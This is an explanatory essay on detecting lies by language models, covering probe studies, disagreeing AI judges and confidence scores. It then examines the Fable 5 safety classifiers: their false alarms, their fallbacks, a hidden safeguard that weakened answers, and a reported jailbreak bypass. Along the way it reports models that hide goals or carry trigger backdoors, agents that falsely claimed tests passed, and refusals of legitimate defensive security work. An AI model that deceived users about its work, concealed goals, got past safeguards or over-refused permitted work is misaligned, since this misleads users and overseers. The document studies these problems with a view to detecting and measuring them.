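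Giving a model more conversation to judge from doesn't obviously improve its deception scores. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language models played 100 games of Werewolf, a party game in which two of the eight players secretly work against the rest. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The AUROC of these scores was only 0.55 to 0.58. Their Brier scores were 0.26 to 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 a player would get by answering 0.5 every time.

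The labels may partly explain this. Werewolves marked 76% of their own statements as deceptive, but ordinary villagers marked 71%, apparently because they counted cautious omissions as deception. The study's figures are also inconsistent. Its summary reports 7,320 statements and deception by werewolves in 31% of turns, while its results table has 324 statements in total. So the study is weak evidence about how well models could detect lies with better labels.

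A gate can sometimes avoid judging the user's claim. OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Its signals include the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the user is usually active. If the system is unsure, the user gets the version for under-18s, and an adult can restore full access by proving their age.

Under the cost rule, this is a low threshold. If treating a teenager as an adult is nine times as bad as the reverse, an account that has a 15% chance of being a teenager's should get the restricted version, even though its owner is probably an adult. The policy is tolerable because a wrongly restricted adult can prove their age. A developer could similarly verify a nurse's licence, but no document proves what a user intends to do with an answer.

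### Probes for lies by the model

Suppose a researcher trains one of two models to have a hidden goal, and both output "I have no hidden goal". A judge that reads only the reply has to give both the same score. A probe might tell them apart because it uses the models' activations, which can differ even when the replies are identical.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues popularised this approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained simple probes on a model's activations as it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested the probes in scenarios that encouraged the model to deceive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate, measured on chats unrelated to deception.

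Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of lies, missing 268 in a thousand instead of 40. A headline result can therefore depend heavily on the threshold, even when the probe stays the same.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) told six small open models to argue for a particular answer to a multiple-choice question, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one. They treated arguments for wrong answers as lies, and used a probe to classify each argument from the model's activations at the end of it. The probe's accuracy was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% on larger ones, and above 90% on a larger reasoning model.

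A probe with high accuracy can still raise too many false alarms. If the 90% accuracy applies equally to right and wrong arguments, the probe would flag one honest argument in ten, far too many for ordinary traffic. Boxo and colleagues also erased the direction in the activations that the probe relied on and trained a new probe on what was left. They found dozens of usable directions in the larger models, and nearly a hundred in two models. With so many directions available, it is hard to tell whether a probe has found deception or something that accompanies it, such as the effort of defending a bad answer. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that asking a model for wrong arguments captures true deception.

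### The strongest results so far

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for probes. It avoids the question of intent by training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. The training set has 163,016 transcripts and is far more varied than earlier sets. In a typical example, a model gives a wrong answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies "Yes". In a matching example, the first answer is right, so the same "Yes" is honest. Because the replies are identical, the probe can't succeed by learning which ones sound like lies.

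They tested the probes on several kinds of lie that differ from the training examples:

| Test | Where the falsehood comes from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents with a secret second task | An instruction to the model | up to 0.987 |
| Answers to politically sensitive questions | The ordinary training of models developed in China | at least 0.98, except on the smallest model |
| Denials of a hidden goal | Extra training by researchers | 0.63 to 0.997 |

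For the coding agents, the researchers inserted a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probe's advantage in AUROC is small, because the best monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977. The advantage is larger at a strict threshold that flags 1% of innocent steps, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a text monitor did.

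The 1% false-positive rate may not hold on new traffic, because the researchers set each threshold on the same episodes they used for the test. The rate also applies to each step. If false positives were independent, an honest agent that takes 50 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in practice.

The test on hidden goals comes closest to the opening example. Two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. A simpler method did about as well across all eight models with hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie. A developer with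 access to the model's word probabilities may therefore be able to get a useful score without a probe.

The political test is also valuable, because nobody told these models to lie or trained them to do so for an experiment. But the researchers used only answers that a judge rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for deception, leaving out the ones in between, which would be hardest for a gate to classify.

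### Why another study found much weaker results

Cooney and colleagues had tested probes on seven of the same eight models and reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. They trained 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour and checked that each belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. One model believes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when the user asks.

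Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is chance. On models they had simply told to lie, three detectors using activations or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the specially trained models, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

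Better training data may explain much of the later improvement. The two studies also used different metrics. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a probe can score well on it and still have a balanced accuracy near 0.5 if its threshold is in the wrong place. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning flagged and the honest denials it didn't, which removes many doubtful cases. Together the studies suggest that the activations contain a usable signal, but not that a developer can set one threshold and trust it on a new model.

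### What counts as deception

Deception scores from different researchers may not measure the same thing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog has caused a false belief, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical.

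Developers can test a model similarly, by changing the information it has about what the user knows and checking whether its answer changes. But this takes many runs, and a gate has to score a single reply.

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) define deception without reference to belief or intent. They count a model as deceptive if it commits itself to something that conflicts with the reference material or goes beyond what the material supports. They put invented and misrepresented sources in one category because a transcript rarely shows which of the two happened. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) define deception as misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of a goal, and try to exclude errors caused by lack of ability.

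Suppose a coding model runs 42 tests and two fail. Here is how the definitions would treat three possible reports:

| Definition | Reads the failures, says "All tests passed" | Misreads the log, says "All tests passed" | Says "40 tests passed" and omits the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Conflict with the evidence (Fogliato and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it implies that nothing failed |
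| Misrepresentation in pursuit of a goal (Xu and colleagues) | Yes, if it serves a goal | No | Yes, if it serves a goal |
| Strategic deception (Smith and colleagues) | Only if the model is trying to mislead the user | No | Only if the model is trying to mislead the user |

A probe that perfectly detected knowing falsehoods would pass the third report, although it could mislead the user just as badly as the first.

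Even with one written definition, judges disagree. Fogliato and colleagues had a simulated user hold 120 conversations with each of three models, and three judges applied the same criteria to each set. These are the shares of conversations that each judge flagged:

| Model under test | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
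| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each rated itself the most honest of the three models. They flagged similar shares of GPT-5.5's conversations, 18% and 20%, but mostly different ones. Of the 36 conversations flagged by at least one judge, only 10 were flagged by both. Opus more often flagged GPT-5.5 for giving way slightly under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual slips. A developer who chooses a judge for a gate is therefore also choosing what counts as deception, regardless of the written criteria.

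Xu and colleagues got much better agreement. Their judge, Claude Fable 5, matched the combined verdict of human reviewers on 97 of 100 cases, probably because their tests put the facts in front of the model being tested. If a tool reports that a file doesn't exist and the model claims to have downloaded it, the judge and the reviewers have little to disagree about.

A gate on an agent can use the same method by comparing the model's claim with the log. It doesn't have to determine whether the model lied or misread the log, since the user should get a correction in both cases. The method doesn't work for questions where the developer has no log or source to check.

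The same study shows why a threshold tested with neutral instructions may not work in other conditions. On long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 1.5% of cases with neutral instructions and in 47.8% when the instructions added pressure, rewards, weak oversight or conflicting demands. A message with a given score would be far more likely to be deceptive in the second setting.

### Telling a lie from an honest mistake

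The same false sentence can be a lie from one model and a mistake from another. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a question about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, which was Intel. A model that always says AMD is mistaken, and one that names a different company each time is guessing. A model that says Intel but switches to AMD whenever the user mentions being a loyal AMD customer seems to be telling the user what they want to hear.

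A gate could use this as a cross-check by asking the question again without the remark about AMD. If the answer changes, something in the conversation influenced it, but that doesn't prove the model lied. Smith and colleagues argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, in which case both answers are sincere. They also point out that a model playing a dishonest character may just be following instructions, without trying to fool anyone.

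Wu and colleagues tried to measure deception in models that had not been told to deceive. They gave 16 models puzzles about who could contact whom through a chain of acquaintances. Their behaviour score is the probability that a model gets a hard puzzle wrong but a simpler question about the same facts right. For their intention score, they divide the model's accuracy on puzzles where the answer is "yes" by its accuracy on equally hard ones where the answer is "no", then take the natural logarithm. If the accuracies are 90% and 60%, the score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

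For most of the models, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder, which Wu and colleagues interpret as evidence of deception. The scores rule out random guessing and a consistent false belief. But a model that tends to overlook a missing link in a long chain, and notices it when asked about that link directly, would score high on both just by making mistakes. Both scores also measure performance over many puzzles, so a gate can't use them to judge a single reply.

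Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a model they had trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to users of the free version, with whom the model behaves normally.

The researchers' explanation is that the model plays a different character for free users, and that this character "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the denial isn't a knowing falsehood, and the probe correctly passed it. The probe may instead have missed a lie. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but a detector is hard to test if its misses can count as evidence that the model wasn't lying.

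### Whether a lying model sounds confident

A gate against hallucinations usually checks answers that the model seems unsure of, so it might pass a lie told with confidence. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidently Deceptive* that whether it does depends on what the model is asked to rate. They had three open models rate each of their own answers on belief, which is how likely the answer is to be correct, and on commitment, which is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged.

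When prompts told the models to give false answers, their average belief in the deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, while their commitment was usually several times higher. Telling Qwen3-32B to sound as certain as possible raised its commitment on one set of questions from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief went from 0.07 to 0.05. In a separate test, human readers compared pairs of deceptive answers and said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time. Commitment, the confidence that persuades users, is therefore a bad score for a gate.

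Low belief is a much better sign of deception. In scenarios that put models under pressure without asking them to lie, it identified Qwen's deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.88 on one benchmark and 0.86 on another, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for low commitment. For GLM-4.7-Flash, low belief reached 0.72 and 0.83. Belief also stayed lower for deceptive answers when the researchers showed the model its answer in a new conversation, without the original instructions. A developer can run this check with an extra call to the model and no access to its activations.

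Semantic entropy would miss a lie that the model repeats in every sample, just as it misses repeated errors. Adding a belief question would catch some of these lies.

A score threshold would still miss some false answers. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever a harmless trigger, such as a woman's name, appeared in the message. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief scores of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of them, none of the confidence scores separated false answers from true ones better than chance. It is unclear whether these answers are lies, since the training may have changed what the models treat as true or just taught them to respond automatically to the trigger, but either way the user gets a false answer with a high score.

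A low belief rating also can't show whether an answer is a lie or an honest guess. A hallucination gate doesn't need to distinguish the two, because it should look up the answer in either case. But a developer who wants to know whether a model is deliberately misleading people does, because an honest guess calls for better information, while a lie calls for investigating the model.

### What would settle the matter

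Researchers mainly need labelled lies from ordinary use and measurements of how often detectors flag honest mistakes, both of which existing tests lack. The rate for honest mistakes matters because they are probably much more common than lies. Suppose a model makes 50,000 honest mistakes and tells 1,000 lies, and a detector catches 94% of the lies. If it also flags 3% of the mistakes, 39% of the false statements it flags are lies. If it flags 30% of the mistakes, because it has partly learned to detect falsehood instead of lying, the share drops to 6%. A test that compares lies only with correct answers can't distinguish these two detectors.

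Coding agents would be a good place to start, because developers keep records of what the agents see and do. Xu and colleagues cite a user of the coding platform Replit who said its agent had fabricated data and test results to hide failures. Developers could collect false reports like these from agents and sort them by what the agent had seen. There is a good case for calling a report a lie if the log clearly shows a failed test, the agent gives the correct result when asked neutrally, and it still tells the user that the test passed. The same report is a mistake if the relevant line was missing from what the agent received.

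The developers would then set a threshold using separate data and count how many reports of each kind the detector flags. If it flagged none of about 300 honest mistakes, they could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate on such mistakes is below about 1%. They would need to repeat this test for each model.

Such a test would still leave out the most worrying lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes something other than what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore label only the lies they can already detect some other way. If a model kept its belief out of its reasoning, actions and answers to neutral questions, researchers would label its lies as honest mistakes, and a probe that correctly flagged them would be scored as wrong.

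## What do false alarms and misses cost, and who pays?

The earlier examples use invented losses of 1 for a wrong refusal and 99 for a miss, because companies rarely publish enough to estimate real ones. The public information about Claude Fable 5 is still incomplete, but there is more of it than for most products. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with an unusually strict gate, changed the gate several times over the next three months and explained most of the changes. Outsiders measured some of the effects.

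### Three months of changes

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but with extra classifiers. At launch, these covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy of it). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

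Another safeguard targeted requests for help with developing leading language models, such as building the systems that train them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original statement that users would not see this safeguard and that no other model would answer instead. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective, for instance by altering the prompt. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

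AI researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics who usually side with Anthropic on safety as well as some who don't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. The main changes to the gate were these:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
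|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad classifiers | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| 10–11 June | Hidden safeguard becomes a visible fallback | More false alarms for a time |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model after a US government order | No access for anyone |
| 1 July | Model returns with a new cyber classifier | Blocks a known bypass in over 99% of cases, but flags more harmless coding |
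| 7 August | New biology classifier, trained on rewritten rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 replaces the cyber classifier again | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |

How much an 85% drop in biology fallbacks reduces total fallbacks depends on biology's share of them. The total falls by about 43% if biology causes half of a product's fallbacks, but by only about 9% if it causes a tenth. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic also applies the 85% figure more narrowly, to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

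Part of the 60% drop in cyber interventions comes from new rules rather than better classification. Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The old classifier was correct under the old rules when it flagged people looking for vulnerabilities.

### Why Anthropic launched with a broad gate

Anthropic's first reason is how bad a miss could be. In one exercise from its *System Card* (2026), six two-person teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a crop disease using Mythos 5. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant-disease specialist.

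Only six teams took part, and they were planning a defence, not a weapon. But if a model can make up for missing expertise in planning a defence, it may also do so in planning a weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 can't replace most world-class experts in developing new biological weapons, though it could materially improve a well-funded expert team's chances.

The second reason is that, according to Anthropic, a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become less common (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

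This argument is stronger than it may seem to a frustrated biologist. If Anthropic had delayed the model, biologists would have used Opus 4.8 in the meantime, which is what they got anyway, so the broad gate left them little worse off than a delay would have. Programmers and lawyers would have had to wait too. The improved classifier arrived 59 days after launch, within the time Anthropic says a delay would have taken.

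The argument weakens the longer the restrictions last. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back after the August update, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### What a user loses in a fallback

Fable 5 refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that Vals AI, which tests language models, had Opus 4.8 answer any question Fable 5 refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score falls to 55.56% when every refusal counts as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

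The difference means Opus correctly answered about 38 questions in every hundred after the gate had stopped Fable 5. A student using the Claude app would have got nearly all of those answers, but a developer who hadn't switched on the fallback would have got refusals. On Vals AI's main index of business tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Exam questions make the fallback look good because Opus 4.8 can answer most of them. The cost is probably higher on long practical tasks. For Fable 5.1, Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and published scores with and without the tasks they had helped with. Those scores allow a comparison:

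| Test | Solved by Fable 5.1 alone | Solved when a fallback took part |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| SRE Bench | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |

The weaker models may not account for the whole gap, because the tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been harder. But on SRE Bench, named for the job of keeping online services running, the gate intervened in three-quarters of the tasks, so someone who paid for Fable 5.1 to do this work would mostly have been using another model.

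An interruption can also waste work already done. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 often refused only after starting an analysis. By then, it had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. Many of these refusals came after the model opened a file of biological data, which suggests that the data, rather than the request, triggered the classifier.

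When Fable 5 falls back to another model in the Claude app, the change lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the flagged message is still in the conversation, Fable 5 may fall back again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* recommends editing the message before retrying.

### When a false alarm follows the rules

An anonymous tester tried to measure how often Fable 5 blocked plainly harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports the results for 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects:

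| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The test is small, nobody has verified it, and it covers the classifiers at only one point in time. The total of 43 blocked questions (36%) also depends on the tester's choice of subjects, and would have been much lower with more philosophy and less biology. But the results are consistent with Anthropic's admission that it had blocked almost all biology queries.

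Whether those 43 blocks were mistakes depends on how a mistake is defined. The question about giraffes and natural selection was harmless, so a student would call the block a false alarm. But if the rules at launch called for flagging nearly all biology, the classifier was working as Anthropic intended.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a safety margin. A classifier with this margin can follow its rules perfectly and still block requests from thousands of harmless people. Developers should therefore report both how often the classifier departs from its written rules and how often it blocks harmless requests. Engineers can reduce the first rate with better training, but the second also depends on the rules that managers choose.

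### Small rates over long sessions

Suppose a gate wrongly flags 0.05% of messages and each message is an independent risk. The chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 40 messages is 1 − 0.9995⁴⁰, or about 2%. Agents make the problem worse because they can take hundreds of steps on one task:

| False alarms per message | 40 messages | 200 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
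| 0.5% | 18% | 63% | 99% |

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions can't be compared with a per-message rate without knowing how long the sessions are. If exactly 5% of sessions had a fallback, the per-message rate would be about 0.13% for 40-message sessions and 1% for five-message sessions. The 5% also includes correct flags.

In practice the risks aren't independent, because the same people keep asking about the same subjects. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that his first message in Claude Code fell back to Opus 4.8 in essentially every session, even when it was just "Hello". One possible explanation is that the classifiers read everything the model reads, including stored memory and files, so a disease researcher's project could trigger them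 before he asked anything.

As with the chemistry questions earlier, an average doesn't show this clustering. If 5% of sessions have a fallback, it could be that every user gets one in one session in twenty, which is a nuisance, or that one user in twenty gets one in every session and has paid for a model they can't use.

The 0.03% of traffic affected by the hidden safeguard was even more concentrated. If the affected organisations had produced 1% of all traffic, 3% of their requests would have received weakened answers, and a session of 40 requests would have had about a 70% chance of at least one.

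### Refusals to people defending computer systems

Security work has the same difficulty as biology, because defenders and attackers use the same words. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports a study by the company Scale AI of 2,390 real requests from a student competition. The students defended live computer systems against professional testers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of them, and the rate varied greatly by task:

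| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack ("hardening") | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. The refusals came from the language models themselves, not a separate gate, so the figures don't apply directly to Fable 5. But a classifier that relies on the same words would make the same mistakes.

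Explaining that the work was authorised led to more refusals. When the researchers removed such statements from the prompts, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model has good reason to give the claim little weight, since an attacker can type it too. But refusing more often because of the claim is justified only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. That may be true, but the study can't show it because it included no attackers.

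The harm a refusal does to a defender depends heavily on timing. During a quiet week, the defender can turn to a manual, but during an attack the same refusal gives the attacker more time. Attackers who use the same model may also get refusals, so Campbell somewhat overstates the case when he argues that they face no equivalent constraint. But they can plan ahead and choose a model that doesn't refuse.

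### Fable 5's best-documented miss

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it and Mythos 5. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore considers the miss minor, since it let people do routine defensive work that the safety margin would normally block.

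If this account is right, the miss did little direct damage, but it had large consequences for people who had never heard of the bypass. Users lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days and had to fall back on other models. A gate that sends 5% of sessions to Opus would take about 380 days to divert as many sessions. Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique, and it wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

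A supporter of the order could reply that the government had to act before anyone knew how far the bypass extended. At that point it had evidence that a new safeguard had failed on a model that its own developer called dangerous. Most of the harm arose because there was no agreed way to judge such a failure quickly.

Anthropic has since proposed one with other companies. It would rate each bypass on four questions:

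- How much does it add to what people can already do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can others find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would rate low on the first question. A universal jailbreak for building cyberattacks could rate high on all four questions.

### Retries and false reports

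Repetition hurts honest users, but it also helps attackers, so a low miss rate per message offers much less protection against someone who can try all day. The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it can also ban accounts that keep trying.

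Testers have not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although Anthropic reported at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also says in its system card that a determined state could have a significant chance of bypassing the gate by getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. A stricter threshold would turn away more harmless users without preventing theft.

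Some misses don't involve dangerous subjects. The system card lists mistakes that Mythos 5 made while working for Anthropic's staff. In one case it claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't, and in another it reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. Fable 5's new classifiers look for risky subjects and attempts to copy the model, so a false report about an ordinary program would pass all of them. A company that counts only violations of its rules on risky subjects and copying would not record either mistake as a miss.

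### Why some errors get noticed

When someone discovers a miss, they can date it, describe it and blame a company for it. The Amazon report was enough to stop a product worldwide. A false alarm usually wastes a few minutes of one person's time, and most people reword the question or use another chatbot without telling anyone. A manager who sees one report of a serious miss and no record of 10,000 abandoned questions will tend to lower the threshold.

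Fable 5's false alarms were an exception because the people affected included researchers and developers who knew how to measure false alarms, had an audience, and could spend their money elsewhere. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Students who couldn't get help with biology homework didn't have comparable influence.

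Misses can go unnoticed too. Someone who gets a dangerous answer has good reason to keep quiet, so the published cases come mostly from testers and are little help in estimating how many others there are. Anthropic responded by keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which helps it find new attacks and false alarms. Businesses lost some privacy as a result. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it didn't want Anthropic to store its private questions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting eligible businesses opt out of retention while it prepared a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage.

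### Visible and hidden gates

Willison quotes Anthropic defending the hidden safeguard on the grounds that users can probe a visible one. An attacker who sees each block can keep rewording a request until it passes, so the developer has to make the gate broader. If attackers can't tell when they have triggered the gate, it can stay narrow and cause very few false alarms. After the reversal, Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

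The argument is sound but incomplete, because a hidden false alarm does more damage than a visible one. The user doesn't know to switch models or appeal, and may build on a bad answer. A wrongly flagged researcher could spend a week looking for a bug that the weakened model's answer left out. The developer doesn't get the complaints that would reveal such mistakes, so only Anthropic can check the claim of "very few false positives".

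Hidden gates also make people suspect that ordinary errors are deliberate. Suppose a model on its own gives poor answers to 5% of questions about training systems, and a hidden gate weakens the answers to another 1%. If someone gets a poor answer, there is a one-in-six chance that the company made it worse on purpose. Willison welcomed the change to a visible fallback but wanted Anthropic to drop the category entirely.

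A fallback to another model can be hard to notice even when it is nominally visible. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. If the gate blocks a streamed reply before it begins, the developer's program receives the Opus answer with no marker in the text. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers to check the usage record, which always identifies the model, but the person reading the reply won't know unless the developer passes this on.

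### Charging for blocked requests

At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that its classifiers blocked before any output. It now charges for such blocks in biology, distillation and language-model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If Opus answers instead, the customer pays for that answer too.

The charge may not deter many attackers. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens of new input, so 10,000 blocked attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. A scientist who submitted 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay $2 for a single wrong block. The charge depends on how long the request is, not how suspicious it is, so people with long documents pay the most, although attacks that need long conversations would also cost more.

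Anthropic says it chose these three categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. But if the rules tell the classifier to flag virology, Anthropic may not count a virologist's harmless question as a false positive, so virologists may find the claim surprising.

The sums are small, but the charge means Anthropic earns money from some of its own mistakes. It could avoid this by charging only accounts with repeated flags, or by refunding users whose appeals succeed.

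### Verified access for professionals

A gate that uses information about the user can treat the same question differently depending on who asks it. Suppose a question is 200 times as common among people who mean harm as among everyone else. If one user in 10,000 means harm, there is about a 2% chance that someone who asks it means harm. If careful vetting reduces the share of harmful users to one in a million, that chance falls to about 0.02%. With a threshold of 1%, the gate should refuse the unvetted user and answer the vetted one.

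Anthropic has two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gives people who do defensive security work looser safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets biologists use Mythos 5.1 with rules designed for professional research, while the other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic offers similar options to users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which have their own fallbacks.

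This addresses the main problem in Campbell's study, because the company confirms the authorisation before the conversation starts and the model doesn't have to judge it from a sentence in a prompt. But users now have to establish their authorisation when they apply for access, which is harder for some than for others. A hospital can fill in forms and wait, but a student, an amateur security researcher or a scientist between jobs may have no organisation to vouch for them. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, so equally qualified people elsewhere were still using the public version.

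Verification doesn't remove misses either. A vetted employee can turn to crime, and an attacker can steal a verified account, which is more useful than an ordinary one because the gate blocks fewer of its messages. Verified users therefore still need some monitoring, even if the threshold for blocking them is much higher.

### Figures that outsiders would need

Suppose Fable 5's launch classifier sent 8,500 more harmless messages per million to Opus than the August version did, and stopped one more dangerous request in every 100 million messages. It would have caused 850,000 unnecessary fallbacks for each extra dangerous request it stopped. If each fallback costs the user ten cents in lost quality and annoyance, the total is $85,000, which is cheap if the answer could have helped someone start an epidemic. If each fallback costs a scientist $100 of working time, the total is $85 million,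 and the launch classifier is much harder to defend.

All of these numbers are invented, and nothing Anthropic has published would let an outsider replace them with real ones. To judge a threshold, people outside the company would need at least:

- the share of messages, sessions and users that the gate affects, with the typical length of a session, and separately for each product and category
- how unevenly the flags fall, such as the share of users who have a fallback in more than half of their sessions
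- how many flags break the written rules, and how many stop harmless requests even though they follow the rules
- the share of known violations that the gate catches, including after repeated attempts
- how much worse the fallback model does on the requests it receives
- how both kinds of error would change if the threshold were slightly higher or lower.

The last item matters most for choosing the threshold. A gate that catches 95% of violations may be set too strictly if a slightly looser setting would catch 94.9% and halve the false alarms. Developers should also date every change to the classifiers and rules, because the outside tests of Fable 5 from June no longer apply to the current product.

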